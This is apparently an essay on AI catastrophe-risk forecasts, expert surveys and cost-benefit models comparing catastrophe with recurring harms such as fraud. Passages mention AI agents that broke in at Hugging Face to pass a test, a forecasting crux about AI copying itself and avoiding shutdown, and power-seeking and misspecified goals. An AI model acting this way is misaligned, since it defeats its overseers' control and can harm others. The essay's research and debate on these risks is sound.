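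Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left either fewer than a million people or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrow, since a permanent world dictatorship would not meet it.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave 25% and the median skeptic 0.10%. After the participants read background papers, debated online and talked by video, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate may not have caused even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately. The median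 skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. To show how far a fairly good crux could move an estimate, they describe a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "no" would lower the skeptic's estimate to 0.41%, while a "yes" would raise it to 3.37%, still far below a 20% risk.

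One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would narrow the gap by about 1.2 points on average. Because this is an average over both possible answers, an unlikely answer could still narrow the gap much more. For example, a one-in-ten chance of narrowing it by 12 points, with no change otherwise, also averages 1.2 points.

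### Agreement about later centuries

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would have at least one of several terrible effects, and the median skeptic gave 30%. But the researchers had also widened the question to include the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement.

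Both groups thought that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics therefore tended to think of AI as a danger that would develop over centuries, with time for people to respond.

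Besides dates, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

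People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still want similar policies. One skeptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

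The METR crux still appears to be open, and it can resolve before its 2030 deadline only if the event happens. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest, but METR was investigating an incident there rather than testing whether a model could copy itself, support itself and resist being switched off. OpenAI also did switch the agents off. Skeptics in the study wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated in the real world, so asking the same 22 people again would be useful. Faster economic growth or better benchmark scores would probably matter less to them, since neither near-term economic effects nor most gains in capability were strong cruxes.

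Some of the people most worried about AI now expect danger sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's phrase includes no probability or date, but it suggests that the years before 2030 matter more in the dispute now than they did in 2023.

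### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also polled a much larger group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

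The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates assume that it happens this century, a condition people often leave out when they quote "2050". If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s.

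A month later the panel considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table's scenario forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The forecasts without a scenario come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article about the panel.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
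|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is about seventeen times their figure for 2030, mainly because 2030 is much closer. Spread evenly over each period, their forecasts come to about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% from then until 2050 and 0.06% after that, so they don't seem to expect the yearly risk to be much higher later on.

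The panel considers a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panel most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. They also gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. If that 25% also assumes the event happens, as seems likely, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

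The same panel also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Someone who accepts the panel's forecasts can therefore expect these losses to more than double by 2031 and also see a serious chance of a single AI disaster in the same period.

### The dangers that worry researchers most

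Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026. The article gives the researchers' median estimate as 10%, and their mean as 18%, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

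The median for much the same question was 5% in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can double after only a small change in opinion. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of respondents in 2023 already gave 10% or more. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) also reports a median of 5% for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

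In 2023 the project also asked about eleven scenarios over the next thirty years. At least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half thought so about six of them. Deepfakes worried the most people, at 86%, according to DailyAI, while more than 70% were concerned about manipulated public opinion and engineered weapons. So a familiar harm drew the most concern even over thirty years. But respondents could be concerned about as many scenarios as they liked, so the 86% who worried about deepfakes didn't necessarily think them worse than engineered weapons.

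A study with a five-year window produced a different ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading each other's anonymous reasons. They gave the highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Neither fraud nor privacy loss made the top five on either measure. This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that near-term risks are mainly everyday ones, because the experts rated the risks over a specified near-term period.

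The same experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. That is about seventy times the 0.3% estimated by the institute's panel. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies defined "catastrophe". The institute required about 800 million deaths, whereas Saeri and colleagues accepted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm to society on a similar scale. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of privacy as an example of such harm to society.

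Fraud could pass this test without any single disaster. The highest estimate of AI-enabled fraud in the United States is about $22 billion a year, or $110 billion over five years. If the experts added up losses in this way, many small thefts would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' numbers may also be higher because they report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

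### How wording changes the answer

The wording of questions affected the forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the corresponding date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that the date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a shift so large that these forecasts can't reliably date the arrival of AGI to within a decade.

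Answers about extinction depend less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of the question all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. At least one version set a limit of 100 years and others set none. Perhaps respondents expect nearly all the danger to come within a century. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit, in which case their answers are no guide to whether the danger is near or far.

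Journalists can also change a forecast by shortening the period it covers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's estimate of over 10% "within the next decade", but the summary above the article gives the period as "this decade", which is about four years instead of ten.

The institute's panel also had a wording problem. In the first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The answers were predicted shares of the panel, but some readers took them for the probability of each scenario. If progress is clearly slow by 2030, nearly everyone will choose "slow", even if that outcome looked unlikely in 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds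 that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, which left people who expected less with no suitable option. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after the criticism.

### Who answers

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its newest survey replied, and their mean answer was 18%. If the researchers who didn't reply would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for the whole profession would be about 6%. The 5% is invented, and those researchers may have been just as worried as the ones who replied, but with so few replies, any estimate for the whole profession depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

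People who choose to attend a talk can be even less typical. In one case, people at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% range. The study attributes the gap between the two groups largely to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress.

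Interviews with insiders have a similar weakness. SMARTmania describes videos in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the videos, found its speakers through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are over-represented. Researchers' answers may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at leading laboratories were.

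Selection affected the adversarial collaboration even more, because the organisers chose people for their opposing views. The 20% and 0.12% figures are therefore useful for studying the disagreement, but they don't show how common either view is.

### The record of underestimating progress

Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts were a little closer, which is a slight reason to trust their view that catastrophe is more likely than the superforecasters think.

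Models again improved faster than experts expected in 2026, while the panel's survey was still open. By METR's measure, the longest task any model could then complete 80% of the time was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be at the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected models to reach eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2030. If the task length keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the pace AISI found, it would go from three hours to eight in about six months.

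The errors go in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several well-known forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

People who underestimate how fast models improve don't necessarily underestimate how many people AI will kill, but the panel's scenarios show roughly how the two are connected. The experts' forecast for cybercrime losses in 2031 is about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is more than twelve times as high, at 1% rather than 0.08%. If the panel has misjudged the speed of AI progress, it has probably misjudged the risk of catastrophe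 by a much larger factor than cybercrime losses.

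## How the length of the window changes the ranking of risks

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts thought an AI catastrophe about seventeen times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. But fraud losses also build up over a longer period, so looking further ahead may not make catastrophe matter more compared with fraud. A small model shows when a longer period changes the comparison.

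### When the window makes no difference

The model compares risks by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In an example from Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, a hazard with a 50% chance of killing 100 people in a given year has an expected loss of 50 lives, and so does a hazard with a 5% chance of killing 1,000.

Suppose a recurring harm costs L dollars a year. Over T years it costs L × T. A catastrophe would cost D, and its hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is h. The chance that it happens within T years is 1 − e^(−hT), so its expected loss is:

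D × (1 − e^(−hT)), or about D × h × T when hT is small

As illustrations, not estimates, this example sets L at $20 billion and D at $100 trillion. D represents 10 million deaths at $10 million each, which is about the value per life that American agencies use when they judge safety rules. The value of L favours the everyday harm, since it is more than twenty times the losses in 2025 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI.

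If the annual hazard h is 0.1%, the catastrophe has an expected loss of about $100 billion a year, five times the recurring harm. Over ten years the totals are about $1 trillion and $200 billion, and the ratio is the same because the window length T multiplies both totals and cancels out. The ratio of the recurring harm to the expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore L/(Dh), where L is the annual recurring harm and D is the damage if the catastrophe happens. The two are equal when h is L/D, or 0.02% a year (one chance in 5,000). If the hazard stays below that, the recurring harm ranks first over any window.

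Over very long windows, multiplying the annual chance of catastrophe by the number of years overstates the risk, because the catastrophe in this model can happen only once. At 1% a year, its chance over a century is 63%, not 100%. The fraud continues for all hundred years, so it counts for more relative to the catastrophe under the exact formula than under the approximation.

Discounting doesn't change the ranking either. Discounting means counting a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, usually by a fixed percentage per year. If a government discounts both harms at 3% a year, next year's fraud and next year's risk of catastrophe both count for about 3% less, so the ratio between them stays the same.

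The choice of discount rate matters most over centuries. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, the minister Andrew Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which covers about a million years of humanity's future, uses a rate of zero for its main results. Over 20 years, a 5% rate reduces the present value of a loss by about 62%, which is a large cut but leaves more than a third of that value.

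### What reverses the order

The window matters once the hazard changes over time. Suppose models become more dangerous each year, so that h = a × t, where t is the number of years from now and a is the yearly increase. The expected loss is then about D × a × T²/2. Doubling the window doubles the recurring harm but quadruples the expected loss from the catastrophe, and the catastrophe overtakes at:

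T* = 2L/(aD)

If a is 0.00002, so the hazard rises by 0.002 percentage points each year, T* is 20 years. If a is five times as large, at 0.0001, T* is 4 years.

The danger may also begin abruptly, for instance because nobody can build the dangerous system before year s. If the hazard is zero until then and h afterwards, the catastrophe overtakes at:

T* = s × hD/(hD − L), provided that hD is greater than L

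With s at 5 years and h at 0.1%, T* is 6.25 years. Once the danger begins, it adds $100 billion a year, so it soon makes up for the five years when it added nothing. With h at 0.025%, just above the break-even rate, T* is 25 years.

The table gives expected losses in billions of dollars, using the approximate formulas.

| Window | Recurring harm | Hazard rises slowly (a = 0.00002) | Hazard rises quickly (a = 0.0001) | No hazard until year 5, then 0.1% a year |
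|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 years | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0 |
| 10 years | 200 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 years | 400 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Two people who agree on every number in the last column can still disagree about which risk ranks highest if one is planning for two years and the other for ten.

The hazard also has to rise faster than the recurring harm. The 2026 panel's forecast for cybercrime losses under slow AI progress implies growth of about 14% a year. If L grows at that rate from $20 billion, the quickly rising hazard overtakes L after about six years instead of four, and the slowly rising one never does.

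If the hazard rises slowly, discounting matters too, because more of the expected loss from the catastrophe falls in later years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, that loss overtakes the loss from everyday harms after about 29 years instead of 20. At discount rates above 10%, it never does.

### What forecasters' numbers imply

Forecasters seem to expect the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to change over time. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, it rises nearly thirtyfold, from about 0.001% a year until 2030 to about 0.036% a year between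 2030 and 2050, then falls slightly to about 0.028% a year.

In the same forecasts, nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030. The ranking reverses over longer periods, with AI three times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

The post converts the forecasts for catastrophe into expected American deaths, about 4,000 by 2030 and 300,000 by 2050. At $7 million per death, the low value it uses, the expected loss is $28 billion by 2030 and $2.1 trillion by 2050. A recurring harm of $20 billion a year would cost $160 billion by 2030 and $560 billion by 2050. So on the 2022 numbers, the everyday harm is the larger risk through 2030, but catastrophe is larger if the period extends to 2050.

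With newer forecasts, catastrophe ranks above recurring harm even in the short window. In 2026 the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.1%, ten times their estimate from four years earlier. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, that would mean about 34,000 expected American deaths, or roughly $240 billion, against about $90 billion of recurring harm over the remaining four and a half years. Because this result depends on a tiny probability that the superforecasters revised so much, the exact date when catastrophe overtakes recurring harm deserves little weight.

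The post's author hadn't checked the calculations, and one result looks odd. To the American government, reducing the AI risk by one-hundredth is worth $8.4 billion for the period to 2050 but only $5.9 billion for the period to 2100, although the longer period contains the shorter one. This happens because the calculation takes a shortcut and discounts every death as if it came at the end of the period. A reader who saw only the two totals might conclude that the risk matters less over a longer period.

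### Safeguards that take years

So far the model covers only harm, but a government can only choose between safeguards. A safeguard that takes k years to put in place and then halves a constant hazard h averts an expected loss of D × h × (T − k)/2 over a window of T years.

Suppose a check on bank transfers takes one year to introduce and then halves the $20 billion harm, saving $10 billion a year. New vaccine factories take four years to build and then halve a hazard of 0.1%, saving an expected $50 billion a year. Over four years, the bank check saves $30 billion and the factories save nothing. Over ten years, the check saves $90 billion and the factories save an expected $300 billion. The factories' total savings overtake the check's after four years and nine months. Different lead times can therefore reverse the ranking even when both harms stay constant.

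Lead time also sets a deadline for starting. If the hazard begins in year 5 and the factories take four years to build, work has to start by the end of year 1. A government that counts harm over only the next two years sees no danger from the catastrophe and decides to wait. If the government starts building in year 5, the factories open in year 9, after four years of danger with an expected loss of $400 billion, half of which they would have averted. Judging a safeguard takes a window that runs well past its lead time, or every slow safeguard will look useless.

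Leigh's lecture explains that governments wait anyway because they pay for prevention early and the benefits arrive later. Governments had warning of new diseases from outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola, yet many rich countries entered the COVID-19 pandemic without enough protective equipment or tests. Prevention in one country also protects people elsewhere, so each government has a reason to hope that others will pay.

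### Harm averted per dollar

Spending on the larger risk doesn't always avert more loss. Suppose the bank check costs $1 billion a year and averts $10 billion. A $1 billion research programme aims to reduce the 0.1% hazard, whose expected loss is $100 billion a year. The programme has to remove a tenth of that hazard to match the bank check. If it removes only a hundredth, it averts $1 billion, and the money is better spent on the bank check, even though the catastrophe is five times as large a risk.

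This is Andrew Ng's point about overpopulation on Mars in numerical form. A person who thinks nobody can yet do useful work on AI catastrophe is claiming that the programme would remove almost none of the hazard, but may still think the hazard is very high.

Returns also fall as spending rises. The first billion dollars may pay for a simple delay on suspicious transfers, while the tenth may pay for investigators who recover very little. The best budget will therefore often fund work on more than one risk, and a ranking of whole risks doesn't show how to divide the money.

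### What should governments pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for transport and environmental rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to get a total risk of at least 17%. If the risk is steady, that is about 1.85% a decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

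They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they think, reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost, if each is valued at $7 million and the benefits are discounted at 7% as though they all came at the end of the decade. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

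The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit our evidence. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call that a low bar, but they don't measure whether the package meets it.

The figure also depends on the assumption that the risk stays constant over time. In a footnote, they accept that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, though people may also be better prepared by then. The package has to remove about a twentieth of this decade's risk if that risk is 1.85%, but more than half of it if the risk is only a tenth as large.

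At most about $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs goes to AI safety and governance, so the calculation is not mainly about AI. A finance minister might also object that passing the cost-benefit test is not enough when money is short. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review of disaster mitigation studies in which the median benefit was about four times the cost, well above the calculation's cautious estimate of 1.6.

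Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the $10 million value of a life. To avoid a 1% chance of death, a person with that valuation would pay $100,000, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. How much of this to spend depends on what the money can achieve, which the model describes as follows:

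remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The model's solution is the value of x at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption today.

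Under Jones's initial assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random over 10 million runs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%.

| | Shulman and Thornley, cautious version | Jones, baseline |
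|---|---|---|
| Event | At least 5 billion deaths from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI | Human extinction by AI |
| Risk without new spending | 1.85% over ten years | 1% over ten years |
| Value of one life | $7 million | $10 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 1% a year |
| Effect of spending | $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points | A year's GDP removes a quarter of the total risk |
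| Result | Benefits are 1.6 times the cost | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year |

Jones is far more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much risk spending can remove. In his baseline, $400 billion, about 1.4% of American GDP, would remove roughly half a percent of the risk, compared with about 5% in their calculation. He recommends such a large budget mainly because he assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that an American life is worth about 180 years of average consumption.

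Jones also treats the window differently from the small model. Lengthening it from five years to twenty lowers his recommended spending from 16.9% of GDP a year to 10.2%, because he keeps the total risk at 1% and people have more years to pay for the same reduction. With a constant yearly hazard, the total risk would be about four times as high over twenty years as over five.

For a sceptic, the most useful part of Jones's model is its conditions for spending nothing. Jones approximates them by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the length of the period in years, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. It also falls below one if money can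 remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

A person who accepts the superforecasters' 0.1% for a lesser catastrophe by 2030 would presumably put extinction lower still, and the model would then give a budget of zero for the short window. That zero depends on Jones's assumption that even the first dollars achieve little, so it doesn't show that cheap research is wasteful. The 15.8% depends on a risk of around 1% and on an untested guess about effectiveness. Jones acknowledged to Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact right number.

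### Is this false precision?

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call such calculations "false precision". They argue that the mathematics obscures how little anyone knows, and that its apparent clarity appeals to powerful decision-makers. Their objection to counting endless future generations doesn't affect the two calculations above, because Jones's baseline gives future people no value, and Shulman and Thornley find that about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive.

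The objection to the probabilities themselves is harder to answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case for it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids hit from how often small ones do. For AI extinction, there is no record of similar events and no reliable theory, so only personal judgement is left. In the 2022 tournament, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster gave chances of extinction by 2100 that differed by a factor of at least 100.

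A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and cannot do so with a guess.

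Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main reasons for thinking the hazard is high. Many arguments for AI takeover start from the observation that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things. Designers have often seen agents learn the wrong goal. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such cases fall far short of what the takeover argument requires.

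He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is weak evidence because a model's answer in a chat may not predict what an agent does in a long task, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But the agents there broke in to pass a test, so the incident doesn't refute his distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it.

A break-even value lets us use the model without trusting any forecast. We only have to judge whether h is above or below L/D, which was one chance in 5,000 a year in the first example. If we replace the $20 billion with the Consumer Federation of America's figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, the break-even falls to about one in 16,000. If the catastrophe would kill one million people instead of ten million, the break-even rises tenfold.

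This answers some of Thorstad's doubts, because his argument concerns AI that seizes power, not people who use AI to make a virus. If takeover made up half of a 0.1% hazard and he were completely right, the remaining 0.05% would still be above the break-even of one in 5,000. Someone who ranks the recurring harm first on these figures has to be confident that the combined risk from all routes to catastrophe is below that level.

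A break-even value resolves disagreement between forecasters only when their estimates are all above it or all below it. If we count only American lives, about 340 million at $10 million each, the break-even risk of extinction against $20 billion a year is about 0.0006% a year. The median superforecaster's 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year, eight times the break-even, and the more worried AI experts are far above it. The very large disagreement between these forecasters doesn't affect the ranking. But the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero, and some of those may be below the break-even. For the period to 2030, even the median superforecaster's estimate was nearly fifty times lower than the break-even, so using a break-even value doesn't remove the need to choose a window.

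Assuming a larger catastrophe also lowers the break-even. If D includes trillions of future people, L/D becomes so small that no one could honestly claim to know that the hazard is below it. Loi and colleagues object to another form of this calculation. Limiting D to people now alive avoids the most extreme results, though that limit is a moral choice rather than a result of the model.

Loi and colleagues' complaint about rights also still applies, because the $20 billion includes nothing for harms such as wrongful arrest. If a government valued such harms at $80 billion a year, L would rise to $100 billion and the break-even hazard to 0.1%. Loi and colleagues would reject this conversion, because they don't think benefits elsewhere can compensate for violating a basic right. The model also gives the catastrophe a single hazard rate and a single cost, so it leaves out slow routes to disaster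 through weakened institutions. They warn that such frameworks tend to omit these routes.

Break-even values are more persuasive when people can compare them with something they have observed, as Shulman and Thornley do for pandemics. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 in a century, which suggests a risk of roughly 1% a year, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly risk by a fifth would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event.

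AI safety research has no such record. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by about one chance in 65,000. Nobody has a way to measure whether a research programme has achieved that reduction, even though it looks easy to achieve.

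## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some people who want everyday harms to come first argue that talk of AI catastrophe is itself harmful, because it takes attention and money away from harms that governments could reduce now. This distraction argument doesn't depend on an estimate of either risk. If it is correct, people have a reason to talk less about catastrophe even if the danger is real.

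### What the argument needs

In June 2023, about a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarize its two main complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Nature's editors thought doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

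Other critics named privacy among the neglected issues. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the law professor Ryan Calo, who wanted attention on privacy, bias, and environmental and social effects because these "are actually happening". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch listed the erosion of privacy alongside misinformation and biased data. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, report the harsher accusation that longtermists and large technology companies together use Terminator-style scenarios to distract regulators from data privacy. None of these lists includes spam or fraud.

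The most convincing version of the argument is about limited resources, not motives. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Richards and colleagues added in a 2023 Noema essay that people take cues from each other about what to focus on, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days of hearings a year and spends four of them on rogue AI. A bill on data brokers may then run out of time that session, even if every member supports it.

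Talk of catastrophe can crowd out AI's present harms on a large scale only if attention is limited, the talk draws attention away from those harms, and policy follows attention. The committee's calendar is limited, but the four days might have been taken from hearings on farm subsidies rather than on AI's harms. A frightening story about AI might also make legislators more interested in everything AI does. And policy may depend less on attention than on lobbying, lawsuits or a scandal.

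Swoboda and colleagues examined a version of the argument in which warnings of extinction lead to effects such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted both investors and people worried about AI. They add that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement as well as executives. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, is not neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, people who claim that the warnings distract from present harms would have to supply the missing evidence.

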